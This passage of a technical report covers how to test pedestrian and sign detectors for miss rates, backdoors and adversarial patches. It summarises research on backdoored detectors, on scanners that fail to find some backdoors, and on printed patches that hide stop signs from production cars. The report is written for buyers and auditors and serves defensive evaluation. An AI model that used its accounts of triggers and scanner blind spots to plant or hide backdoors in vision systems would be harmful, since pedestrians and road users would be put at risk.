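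To support a limit of 1 miss in 100,000 encounters, testers need about 300,000 encounters without a miss. At 10 encounters an hour, that takes 30,000 hours of driving. If every silent miss causes harm, the requirement tightens the limit to 1 in 10 million, which takes 3 million hours to test.

If the detector misses someone, the test has to be longer. The upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n* after one miss, 6.3/*n* after two and 7.8/*n* after three, so a single miss increases the number of encounters needed from 300,000 to about 474,000.

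A good detector can easily fail a test that allows no misses. If the limit is 1 miss in 100,000 encounters, a detector that misses 1 in a million is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26% chance of at least one miss in a test of 300,000 encounters. The team should therefore decide beforehand how many misses it will allow and how long the test will run. Stopping as soon as the results look good makes the bound on the miss rate too optimistic. Retraining the detector on the encounters it missed and rerunning it on the same recordings has the same effect, because the detector has then been trained on part of the test data.

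The bound also gets much weaker for each condition separately. In the following invented test, the detector missed nobody in 300,000 encounters:

| Condition | Encounters tested | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 240,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| Night with street lighting | 45,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Night without street lighting | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Fog | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
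| All conditions | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The detector passes the test overall but could still be missing 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in fog. If 1 encounter in 500 involves a wheelchair user, the test includes about 600 such encounters, enough to show only that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 200 of them.

Meeting the limit separately in all four conditions would take 1.2 million encounters. If a team can't collect that many, it can record more encounters in the difficult conditions and fewer on clear days, then weight each condition's miss rate by its share of real encounters. Without the weights, fog would count far too much in the overall miss rate.

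### Why extra frames add so little

A detector usually produces the same result on successive video frames, so 300,000 frames don't count as 300,000 independent tests, even though a camera can record that many in less than three hours at 30 frames per second.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. Suppose each encounter contributes *m* frames, and the results of any two frames from the same encounter have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same. The variance of the measured miss rate is then larger than for independent frames by a factor of:

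design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the number of independent frames that would carry the same information. For 30 frames of the same person with a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.9 = 27.1, so the frames are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Recording the person for ten times as long barely changes this number, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.1.

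If a team collects 300,000 such frames from 10,000 encounters and treats them as independent, it will claim a miss rate below 1 in 100,000. The frames are equivalent to about 11,000 independent ones, which support a bound of only about 1 in 3,700. Both bounds are also on misses per frame, which the requirement doesn't limit. The simplest solution is to record one result per encounter, namely whether the detector found the person in time.

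Encounters can also resemble one another. Fifty pedestrians recorded on one evening share the same weather, street and camera. Even if the correlation between their results is only 0.02, the design effect is almost 2, so the team needs almost twice as many encounters as it would if they were independent. Recording on more days and in more places usually helps more than recording for longer.

The railway signal data have the same problem. Andéol and colleagues kept frames five seconds apart to avoid showing the same signal repeatedly, but each video still supplied 83 images on average. If we assume a correlation of just 0.05 between images from the same video, the 3,414 images provide about as much information as 670 independent ones.

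### Simulated scenes and altered images

Because real fog and real near misses are rare, testers also create artificial ones. In a corruption test, they add blur, noise, darkness or fog to a clear image. A common fog model mixes each pixel with grey light, and contrast falls exponentially with distance. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps about 22% of their original contrast.

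If the detector finds a pedestrian in the clear image but not in the altered one, testers know that the alteration caused the miss. They can increase the fog step by step until the detector no longer finds pedestrians at the car's stopping distance. They don't need labels, because they can use the detector's boxes on the clear image as the reference. However, comparing against those boxes never reveals people whom the detector misses in both images.

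A detector's performance in artificial fog may not predict its performance in real fog. Taylor and colleagues describe DA-Detect, a training method that raised a detector's mAP on artificially foggy street scenes from 23.4 to 42.3. In their comparison on real fog, it had no clear advantage, with scores of 20.4 and 21.4. A uniform layer of grey doesn't reproduce the way real fog comes in patches, scatters headlights and leaves drops on the lens.

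A full simulator can also create scenes that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a van. Its labels are complete because the software placed every object. But 300,000 simulated encounters without a miss put an upper bound on the miss rate only within the simulator. If all the pedestrians come from 50 body models, the results are strongly correlated, and the effective sample size may be closer to 50. Neither method is likely to trigger a backdoor.

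Simulation is more useful for estimating how often the detector misses people in a given situation than for estimating how often that situation occurs. For example, field recordings can show how often a child runs out from behind a vehicle, and the team can use a simulator to estimate how often the detector misses the child when one does. To support that estimate, the team should recreate some real recordings in the simulator and check that the detector misses the same people in both.

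### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

Once a team has labelled test images, it can also use some of them to choose the confidence threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to do this that keeps the expected error below a chosen level, α, whatever model produced the scores. For a detector, it works as follows:

1. The team sets aside *n* labelled images that nobody used for training. These are the calibration images.
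2. It gives each image a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of its objects that the detector misses.
3. It calculates the average loss, called the observed risk, at many different thresholds.
4. It picks the highest threshold that meets this condition:

(*n* × observed risk + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 calibration images and α = 1%, the left side is (1,000 × observed risk + 1) ÷ 1,001. The observed risk can therefore be at most 0.901%, slightly below the 1% target.

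The extra 1 stands for the next image the detector will see. If that image and the 1,000 calibration images come from the same source in random order, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss equals the average loss of all 1,001. The team doesn't know the next image's loss, so the formula assumes the worst case, which is 1. The method also requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss. This holds for misses as long as a lower threshold only adds boxes.

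The method can also set parameters other than the threshold. In their railway tests, Andéol and colleagues left the threshold at 0.3 and enlarged the detector's boxes until they fully covered at least 90% of the signals on average. On the test images, between 9% and 12% of signals were not fully covered, close to the 10% target. No enlargement was enough for two of the three pretrained detectors, because they returned no boxes at all for too many images.

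Meeting the target could also make the boxes much less useful. One detector's boxes had to grow about thirteenfold by Andéol and colleagues' measure. Their loss counts a signal as covered even if it takes several boxes together to cover it, so the enlarged box around one signal can cover a neighbouring signal that the detector missed. The reported 10% is therefore not the miss rate that the requirement refers to.

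Lowering the threshold can add many false alarms, as in the night images with up to 117. Taylor and colleagues propose that the team instead choose λ, the number of false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss. A second model estimates the probability that each box contains a real object, and the detector keeps the box if that probability is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. In real fog, about 17% of the boxes near that cutoff contained real objects, so the model's estimates there were too low and the rule probably discarded some boxes it should have kept. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a limit on misses but have not yet tested it.

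### What an average guarantee leaves out

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the guarantee averages over the calibration data as well as the new image. One team's miss rate, with its own calibration images, may therefore be above α. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated one experiment on 1,000 random splits of COCO, using a classifier that lists the kinds of object in an image. With α = 10%, it missed 9.96% of the classes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, nearly half of the splits exceeded 10%. Some of this spread comes from the limited number of test images, but a team that needs 95% confidence should still calculate an upper bound on separate data.

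The guarantee also averages over conditions. If a detector misses 0.5% of objects by day, and 95% of the images are from daytime, it can miss 10.5% at night and still meet a target of 1%. Calibrating separately for each condition fixes this, but the car has to identify which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from the camera image alone and couldn't isolate fog.

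Empty images can hide misses in the same way. An image with no pedestrians has a loss of 0, so if 90% of the calibration images are empty, the detector can miss 10% of the pedestrians in the rest and still meet the 1% target. For a safety requirement, each calibration example should be an encounter with a pedestrian, and its loss should be 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't.

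The argument about random order fails under distribution shift. A threshold set on clear-day images has no guarantee at night, because a night image is not equally likely to be any of the 1,001. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for this case, which is α plus the sum of the statistical distances between each calibration image's distribution and the new image's. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. With 1,000 calibration images, a distance of only 0.001 for each adds up to 1, and the bound then allows any miss rate. The bound describes the worst case, so the true miss rate may rise much less, but the team can't tell from the calibration data whether it will.

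Very small targets need very large samples even without shift. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that the target α can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1) for a loss between 0 and 1. At that limit, the detector must miss nothing in the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration encounters, the smallest target is 1 in 1,001. A target of 1 in 100,000 takes at least 99,999 encounters if the detector misses nobody at the chosen threshold, and 199,999 if it misses one person. These samples are smaller than the rule of three requires, but only because the guarantee covers an average and doesn't give 95% confidence in the threshold the team actually uses.

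## Checking training data and models for backdoors

A detector can meet its requirement on every recording the buyer has and still contain a backdoor, because ordinary recordings almost certainly don't include the trigger that activates it.

Once the trigger appears, the detector can fail in several ways:

| Effect | What the detector reports | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | No box for an object that is present | A car drives towards a pedestrian who isn't on its list |
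| Relabelling | A box with the wrong class | The planner treats a pedestrian as a pole |
| False objects | Boxes where there is nothing | A car brakes for no reason, or an operator stops trusting alerts |
| Scene-wide failure | One of these errors across the whole image | The car loses every road user at once |

Backdoors also vary in how many bounding boxes they affect. *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes models from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, in which the trigger removes or relabels either a single box or every box of one class.

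### Why a tampered model passes an ordinary test

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) built tampered detectors in *BadDet+* and compared them with clean ones. On COCO, the clean Faster R-CNN had an mAP (the usual benchmark score) of 37.0, and the tampered one had 36.07. When they put the trigger on objects in the test images, one object at a time, 98.46% of those objects disappeared from the output.

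Few buyers would worry about a difference of less than one point, and a buyer without a clean copy of the model wouldn't know about it. But tampering lowered the score of DINO, a transformer-based detector, from 50.4 to 44.43, which a buyer might notice by comparing it with the published figure.

The attack was weaker on real objects. When the trigger was added digitally to pictures of traffic signs, the detectors missed 93% to 98% of the signs, depending on the detector. They missed 60% to 85% in photographs of real signs with a physical trigger.

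### Attack success and true detection

When evaluators test a detector against a known backdoor that makes objects disappear from its output, the *attack success rate* is the share of objects with the trigger that the detector does not report under their true class. This includes objects it would have missed anyway, so evaluators should also measure misses on the same objects without the trigger.

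For relabelling attacks, the attack success rate is the share of objects with the trigger that the detector reports under the attacker's class. This rate can greatly overstate how many objects are silently lost, because a detector can report the same object under two classes. Non-maximum suppression deletes overlapping boxes only within a class, so a pedestrian can have both a "pole" box and a "person" box. The attack then counts as a success even though the planner still receives the "person" box.

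Dunnett and colleagues therefore also measure the *true detection rate*, the share of objects with the trigger that the detector still reports under their true class. They compared their own relabelling attack with BadDet, an earlier one from 2022, on a detector called FCOS:

| | BadDet | BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.45% | 99.28% |
| True detection rate | 75.94% | 2.78% |
| Objects reported only under the wrong class | about 24% | about 97% |

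The last row follows from the other two. BadDet left 24.06% of objects without their true label, and nearly all of these were given the attacker's label. The newer attack causes about four times as many silent relabellings as BadDet, even though their success rates are similar.

An extra box with the true label doesn't always protect the pedestrian, because a tracker that keeps only the highest-scoring label for each object might discard the true one. Evaluators should therefore apply both measures to the list that the planner uses.

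Some earlier studies measured disappearance by how far mAP fell on images with the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues object that mAP also falls when a detector duplicates or misplaces boxes, so a large fall doesn't prove that objects disappeared. They also found that earlier attacks that worked with the trigger at one size or position often failed at others. Testing at a single position can therefore make a backdoor look more reliable than it is.

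### Where the data and weights came from

A buyer doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one, and so can't calculate either measure. The checks available to a buyer need different kinds of access:

| Check | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|
| Provenance | The supplier's records and a right to inspect them |
| Search for a trigger | The model's weights and a few clean images |
| Comparison of raw predictions | The boxes before merging, several hundred clean images and the number of training objects in each class |
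| Test of each image | The detector's confidence scores on several altered copies of the image |
| Purification of each image | The detector's ordinary output on 45 altered copies of the image |

Provenance is the record of where the training data and weights came from and who could have changed them. It makes sense to start here, because the buyer can ask for the records before signing a contract. Developers rely heavily on public datasets and on models that others have already trained, and no single organisation can fully vet these, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on TrojAI. A buyer might ask:

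- Which datasets did the supplier use, in which versions, and who labelled them?
- Did training start from weights that someone else had published?
- Who ran the training, and on whose computers?
- Who has been able to replace the model file since then?

The questions about weights and training matter as much as those about data. Dunnett and colleagues found that attackers who could alter only the training data could rarely make arbitrary objects disappear reliably. Their own attack assumes control of the training process, which they consider realistic because companies often outsource training or build on weights from outside sources.

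Checking the training data is still necessary. In *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), tampering with the data alone made one chosen class of object disappear from the detector's output in 69.3% to 99.9% of attempts.

A buyer can inspect a random sample of the training images, but finding rare altered images takes a very large sample, as it does in an audit for missed pedestrians. The inspector also has to recognise the alteration, and a clean dataset doesn't rule out tampering during training.

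The buyer should also record a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Comparing hashes confirms that the installed model is the one the buyer tested, but not that the tested model was free of backdoors.

Checking provenance doesn't examine how the model behaves, so it has no detection rate or false-alarm rate. It works best against an outsider who plants malicious data in a public dataset or swaps a file, because a dishonest supplier can write false records.

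### Searching the model for a trigger

If the supplier hands over the weights, the buyer can search for a trigger directly. ODSCAN, which a team led by Purdue University developed for TrojAI, does this as follows:

1. It uses a few clean images to choose pairs of classes that a backdoor might link, such as "person" and "pole".
2. For each pair, it gradually adjusts a small pattern so that more boxes switch from the first class to the second.
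3. It concentrates on the boxes that respond most strongly, which shortens the search.
4. It flags the model if the final pattern works often enough and the wrong labels have high enough confidence.

Speed was a major obstacle. A detector has thousands of candidate boxes, and scanners designed for image classifiers took about 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed 10 minutes. Reese and colleagues report that ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds.

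TrojAI held two competition rounds on object detection. Teams developed their scanners on practice models and then submitted them for testing on separate models, according to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024). The main score was AUC, the probability that a scanner rates a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

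| | Round 10 (August 2022) | Round 13 (February 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two architectures, one dataset | More varied architectures and datasets |
| ODSCAN's AUC | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Result | Second, just behind a customised version from the same group | First, 21.4% ahead of the next team |

ODSCAN averaged 94% accuracy across 594 models from the two rounds, 290 of them tampered with. Six scanners adapted from image classification averaged 61%. The 6% of verdicts that ODSCAN got wrong could be missed backdoors, false alarms or a mixture.

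Reese and colleagues note that Round 10 favoured a different approach, in which a scanner learns from many models already known to be clean or tampered with. Some of these scanners check the weights for statistical anomalies. They are fast but work best on small models and with a set of reference models, which the buyer of a single commercial detector is unlikely to have.

ODSCAN did far worse in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It flagged none of the 216 detectors that the team had trained with scene-wide backdoors. ODSCAN looks for a trigger that turns one class into another, but these backdoors affected all objects at once. It also assumes the trigger has a simple form. Giving it more than three times as many search steps didn't help.

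Wang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, which calls for some caution. But the mismatch they describe is a plausible explanation, and a buyer can't know in advance which kind of backdoor to expect. In further tests that included backdoors affecting individual objects, ODSCAN's average AUC was 0.58, far below its TrojAI scores. So a good competition result may not carry over to models trained by someone else.

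Clean models can also cause false alarms, because a search can find a pattern that fools them more than half the time. ODSCAN often reconstructs a real trigger only well enough to work 50% to 70% of the time, so it also checks confidence, since the success rate alone can't separate clean models from backdoored ones.

TrojAI's researchers use the term "natural Trojans" for weaknesses that a model develops by itself, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these too. A flagged model may therefore be unsafe even if its supplier is honest.

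### Comparing raw predictions with the training data

Wang and colleagues propose checking for backdoors using the many raw predictions a detector produces before non-maximum suppression. In a clean model, each class's share of these predictions roughly matches its share of the training data. Training a backdoor into the model disturbs this match, even on images without the trigger. The check doesn't require the weights or any guess about the trigger.

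Their method, DistScan, runs the detector on clean images, counts the raw predictions in each class and discards those with a confidence below 0.0005. It then measures how far the class shares (P) differ from those in the training data (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ Σ P × ln(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q × ln(Q ÷ M)

M is the average of P and Q, and each sum runs over all classes. Identical shares give a divergence of 0, and shares with no class in common give about 0.69. For example, if people make up 60% of the training objects and cars 40%, but the raw predictions are 40% people and 60% cars, the divergence is about 0.02. DistScan flags the model if the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold.

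Wang and colleagues tested it on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN with two datasets, using 18 tampered models for each combination of detector, dataset and effect:

| Scene-wide effect | DistScan caught | ODSCAN caught |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | 70 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Relabelling | 66 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| False objects | 68 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

DistScan wrongly flagged one of 18 clean models in one of the 12 comparisons and none in the other 11. With only 18 clean models per comparison, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15% even when none were flagged. All the rates are also best cases, because the thresholds used were those that gave the highest accuracy on these same models. A buyer would have to set the threshold without knowing which models are clean.

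The method did less well in further tests that added other backdoors and two more architectures. Its average AUC there was 0.87, still better than ODSCAN's 0.58.

Small changes in how a buyer runs the check can greatly reduce its accuracy. For Faster R-CNN, the clean images have to be crops that each show a single object. With ordinary full images, the check's accuracy on one dataset fell from 96.3% to 67.6%. On the other dataset, raising the confidence cutoff from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. The buyer also depends on the supplier for the class counts, and a supplier who has tampered with the model has a reason to misreport them.

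A third scanner, Module Inconsistency Analysis, works only on two-stage detectors. It checks whether the network that proposes objects disagrees with the one that labels them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it caught 56% to 89% of models with backdoors that caused scene-wide disappearance or relabelling, but none of those with backdoors that caused scene-wide false objects. In the relabelling tests on COCO, it also wrongly flagged two thirds of the clean models.

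### Testing each image in use

A buyer who can't inspect a model can check its input images for signs of a trigger. One method is TRACE, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2025. According to Dunnett and colleagues, TRACE makes strong changes to the background and measures how much each object's confidence score varies. The score of an object with a trigger stays unusually steady, presumably because the trigger largely determines the output.

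TRACE checks individual images rather than the model. It could therefore catch a backdoor that earlier checks missed, but only when someone uses the trigger. By then a car may already be approaching a pedestrian, so the extra runs of the detector must finish early enough for the car to respond.

When a backdoor makes a detector miss a pedestrian, the detector reports no box for that pedestrian, so the buyer has no score to compare. Anyone considering TRACE should therefore ask for its detection rate on disappearance attacks separately from its results on attacks that relabel objects or add false ones. Dunnett and colleagues did not evaluate test-time methods, so their results don't show whether TRACE would detect BadDet+.

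False alarms matter more when a test runs on every camera frame than in a one-off scan of the model. At 30 frames per second, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of frames would produce 18 false alarms a minute. The buyer needs a false-alarm rate measured on its own footage and a rule for combining results from successive frames.

### Cleaning the image instead of rejecting it

ODPure, a method from Zeng and colleagues, is meant to remove the trigger's influence so that the detector can keep working. It makes 45 altered copies of each image by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at three strengths each. An image-restoration model repairs the copies, and the detector runs on each one. ODPure then groups similar boxes and keeps an object only if its group contains at least 10 boxes.

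ODPure is based on the idea that ordinary objects survive most kinds of damage about equally well, while a trigger stops working under some of them. This is compatible with the steadiness that TRACE relies on, because TRACE changes the background and leaves the trigger alone, whereas ODPure damages the trigger too.

Zeng and colleagues tested ODPure on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN with two datasets. They also tried triggers that they had chosen to resist it:

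| Effect | Attack success without ODPure | With ODPure | With ODPure and resistant triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 87.7% to 94.6% | 1.5% to 17.4% | 19.8% to 72.6% |
| Disappearance | 69.3% to 99.9% | 18.9% to 28.0% | 17.8% to 56.4% |
| False objects | 65.1% to 99.8% | 0% | 6.7% to 57.0% |

ODPure removed all false objects in the standard tests, but about a fifth to a quarter of disappearance attacks still succeeded. The agreement rule may be part of the reason, because it keeps an object only if it appears often enough to produce 10 matching boxes. This filters out false boxes that don't keep appearing, but it also leaves out a missing pedestrian who reappears too few times.

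The method takes about 15 seconds per image on a single graphics card, during which a car's camera records 450 more frames. Zeng and colleagues suggest using it for offline audits, dataset cleaning and checks in the cloud. It might also suit ranger alerts, where a patrol needs several minutes to respond anyway.

ODPure doesn't classify images or models as tampered with, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate in the usual sense. A buyer could compare its output with the detector's original output and investigate any object that appears in only one of them. This comparison could serve as an alarm, but someone would first have to measure how often the two outputs disagree on clean images.

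### What to do with a suspect model

Further training on clean images may not remove a backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their tampered traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, using two standard methods. In most cases, the disappearance attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time. A larger clean dataset might work better, but a company that retrains a bought model on a few of its own images shouldn't assume that the retraining makes the model safe.

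Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may still contain part of it. For a safety function, the more cautious response is to reject the model and train a new one from trusted weights and data. Retraining after a false alarm is expensive, so before rejecting a model, a buyer should repeat the scan with a different method and ask the supplier to explain the result.

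### How much a clean audit lowers the risk

The value of a clean result depends on how common backdoors are and which kinds the scanner can catch. Suppose 1 detector in 1,000 contained a backdoor, and a scanner caught 94% of these while wrongly flagging 6% of clean models. These rates are invented, though the last two match ODSCAN's overall accuracy in TrojAI. A model that passed would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of containing a backdoor, and a model that failed would have only about a 1 in 65 chance.

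If the scanner can't detect the backdoor at all, a pass leaves the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 1,000. ODSCAN, for example, couldn't detect the scene-wide backdoors. Adding a second scanner that works differently reduces this problem but produces more false alarms. The audit report should therefore list the exact model file, the scanners used, and the kinds of backdoor each scanner has detected on that architecture.

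A clean audit also covers only tampering with the model. An untampered detector can still miss someone who is carrying an adversarial patch or is in the dark. Any retraining or update produces new weights, which need a new audit.

The example's probability of 1 in 1,000 is a guess, because the experiments don't show how common backdoors are. The researchers made the tampered detectors themselves, so the results show that an attack is possible and that ordinary tests can miss it. Reese and colleagues call the threat real, but the example in their summary, a tampered system for detecting network intruders, is hypothetical. None of the failures in Tempe, the Tesla investigation or Antioch showed signs of a backdoor.

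A backdoor in a deployed detector would be hard to document. The log would lack a bounding box for the missed object, as it does after an ordinary miss. To identify the cause, investigators would need the original image and the exact model file, and would have to notice that the same kind of object was present each time the detector failed. A single incident would rarely reveal that pattern, so the lack of a confirmed case would be only weak evidence that detectors in use are free of backdoors.

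## Adversarial patches and provable defences

An adversarial patch is a pattern that makes a detector fail, and it might be on a bag, a T-shirt or a sticker. Because the detector itself hasn't been tampered with, checking the model and its training data won't reveal the problem. Whoever carries the patch needs no access to the car or the camera.

### How a printed pattern changes a detection

A detector scores each candidate box using the visual patterns in and around it. In training, it learns to associate certain patterns, such as the outline of a head and shoulders, with people. It also responds to patterns that ordinary scenes never contain, and some of these responses are strong enough to outweigh the evidence that a person is there. A pedestrian who would normally score 0.9 might then score 0.2, and the detector would not report them.

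In a hiding attack, the patch makes the detector miss an object. In an appearing attack, it makes the detector report something that isn't there. Other patches change an object's label. The patch doesn't have to cover its target, because the detector also uses an object's surroundings to score it.

An adversarial patch changes a small area of the image a lot, while another kind of attack changes every pixel slightly, which in practice requires access to the image file or the camera feed. A defence proven against one kind may give no protection against the other.

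### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) is an early claim of success outside the laboratory, in which altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. A broader test had more mixed results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four cars of model years 2023 and 2024.

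They reproduced three published attacks and made each pattern on two public detectors, because the software in the cars is secret. Not every car recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. They drove each combination three times:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations in which the sign stayed hidden every time | 2 |
| Combinations in which the attack never worked | 28 |
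| Overall success rate | 6.67% |
| Average success rate in the original papers | 51.6% |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car. The attacks are therefore unreliable across cars, but a driver of that model could lose stop sign warnings every time.

Memory may explain some of the cars' resistance. When the researchers showed a sign for one to three seconds and then removed it for up to a minute, three of the four cars kept it in memory until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments, and the patch independently has a 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign throughout only 35% of the time. Memory makes an appearing attack easier, since one false detection is enough.

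Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car that missed stop signs has this memory, and the one car without it resisted every attack. Many patterns probably failed because they didn't transfer from the public detectors to the car's own model.

The test conditions also made detection easier. The tests took place on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, the limit at the test site. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so it has far more chances to detect the sign. Three failures in a row are also weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three tests about one time in 16.

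### Whether the rest of the system absorbs the attack

A patch can fool the detector without changing what the car does. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which concerns pedestrians in patterned T-shirts, therefore separates model-level tests of the detector's output from system-level tests of whether the car slows down and stops.

The argument that the system withstands most attacks rests partly on a simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then removed stop sign detections at those rates in a simulator with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30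 or 35 mph.

The attacks mostly worked when the sign was far away. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was following the sign in time for the car to brake.

The same study also contains the best evidence against relying on absorption. Designing the patterns for the distances at which the car has to decide whether to brake raised the share of runs in which it ran the sign from 0% to about 70%. The original result also depended on the settings. Across a range of trackers and braking limits at 35 mph, one unmodified attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and its redesigned version in 98%.

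The tracker gave pedestrians less protection, even against an attack designed only to fool the detector. A published T-shirt pattern led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned one in 82%. The shirt may not have caused some of these collisions, because the oldest detector, YOLOv2, couldn't detect even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. Without YOLOv2, the figures are 33% and 82%.

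The simulator removed detections at random in each frame, but real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, so the tracker may be less protective than it appeared in simulation.

Other parts of a car can also correct a fooled model's output. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches against three camera-only driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Patches on the road made all three stop for no reason. Patches meant to steer a car out of its lane changed the model's output, but in two of the systems the steering controller or GPS-based rules corrected it. When the researchers switched off the GPS rules in one system, the car left its lane.

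These rules work because GPS provides independent evidence of where the road goes. GPS can't show whether a pedestrian is on the road, so independent evidence of that must come from another sensor, such as lidar. But Wong and colleagues note that other researchers have built objects that evade lidar or combined sensors.

The simulated attackers in both studies knew the model they were attacking, but those who tested the production cars did not. The low success rate on real cars therefore depends partly on the models staying secret. They may not stay secret for the life of a car, and a school or reserve that uses an open-source detector can't rely on secrecy at all.

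A surveillance system has no braking distance to limit the attack, but it can observe an intruder over many frames. If a few detections are enough to trigger an alert, an intruder wearing a patch has to evade detection in nearly every frame.

### What a provable defence promises

Most defences against patches look for suspicious patterns or train the model on examples of attacks. Their developers test them against known attacks, but a new attack may get through. A provable, or certified, defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed against a particular object in a particular image. For example, the proof might apply to any attack that uses one square patch covering 1% of the image, with any pattern and in any position. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

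Evaluators run the proof on every labelled object in a test set. *Certified recall* is the share of objects for which it succeeds. For the rest, an attack may or may not exist. Certified recall covers only the test images, because the proof requires the pedestrian's true location, which the car doesn't have on the road. A team can expect a similar share of protected objects in use only if the test images resemble what the car's camera will see.

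### Masking the patch

The defence doesn't know which part of the image might contain a patch, so it covers many different areas in turn and runs the detector again each time.

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, do this as follows:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, cover everything on one side and run the detector on the rest, then do the same with the other side. This takes 120 runs.
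3. Run the detector on the full image as well.
4. Discard boxes from the covered images if at least 60% of their area lies within a box of the same class from the full image, because they are probably duplicates.
5. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap and add them to the list.

Suppose an image is a grid of six columns, A to F, and four rows. A pedestrian fills all eight cells of columns C and D. We assume the detector finds her whenever at least half of her is visible and no part of the patch is. The grid has five vertical and three horizontal interior lines, and each line gives two covered images, so there are 16 in total.

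Now she wears a patch on one cell, in column D, row 2. The detector misses her in the full image. When the defence covers columns D to F, it hides the patch and column C still shows half of her, so the detector finds her. It also finds her when the defence covers rows 1 and 2. The other 14 covered images either leave the patch visible or show too little of her, but the defence needs only one detection to put her back on the list.

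To certify her, evaluators have to check every position that the patch could take:

| Where the patch is | Area to cover | Cells of the pedestrian left | Does the detector find her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell in column A or B | Columns A and B | 8 of 8 | Yes |
| One cell in column C | Columns A to C | 4 of 8 | Yes |
| One cell in column D | Columns D to F | 4 of 8 | Yes |
| One cell in column E or F | Columns E and F | 8 of 8 | Yes |
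| Four cells in the middle of her body | Rows 1 to 3, or rows 2 to 4 | 2 of 8 | No |

The defence therefore protects her from any one-cell patch, whatever is printed on it, but can't guarantee the same for a two-by-two-cell patch.

An attacker could try to exploit step 4 by creating a false box in the full image, so that the defence discards the good box as a duplicate. For this to work, the false box would have to cover at least 60% of the good one. The good box here covers four of the pedestrian's eight cells, so the false box would cover at least 0.6 × 4 ÷ 8, or 30%, of her. The false box stays on the list, so the planner would still receive a box on her.

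*DetectorGuard* (2021), the first provable defence of this kind for object detectors, raises an alert instead of recovering the object. It adds an image classifier designed so that a small patch can corrupt only a limited part of its evidence. The classifier searches the image for areas that seem to contain an object, and the defence raises an alert if any of these areas has no matching box from the detector. An alert can be enough if the car has time to respond, because the failure is no longer silent.

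Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences on the same detector. For COCO, with a patch covering 1% of the image, they found:

| | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Objects certified, patch far from the object | 13.7% | 41.5% |
| Objects certified, patch close to the object | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| Objects certified, patch anywhere, including on the object | 3.0% | 15.5% |
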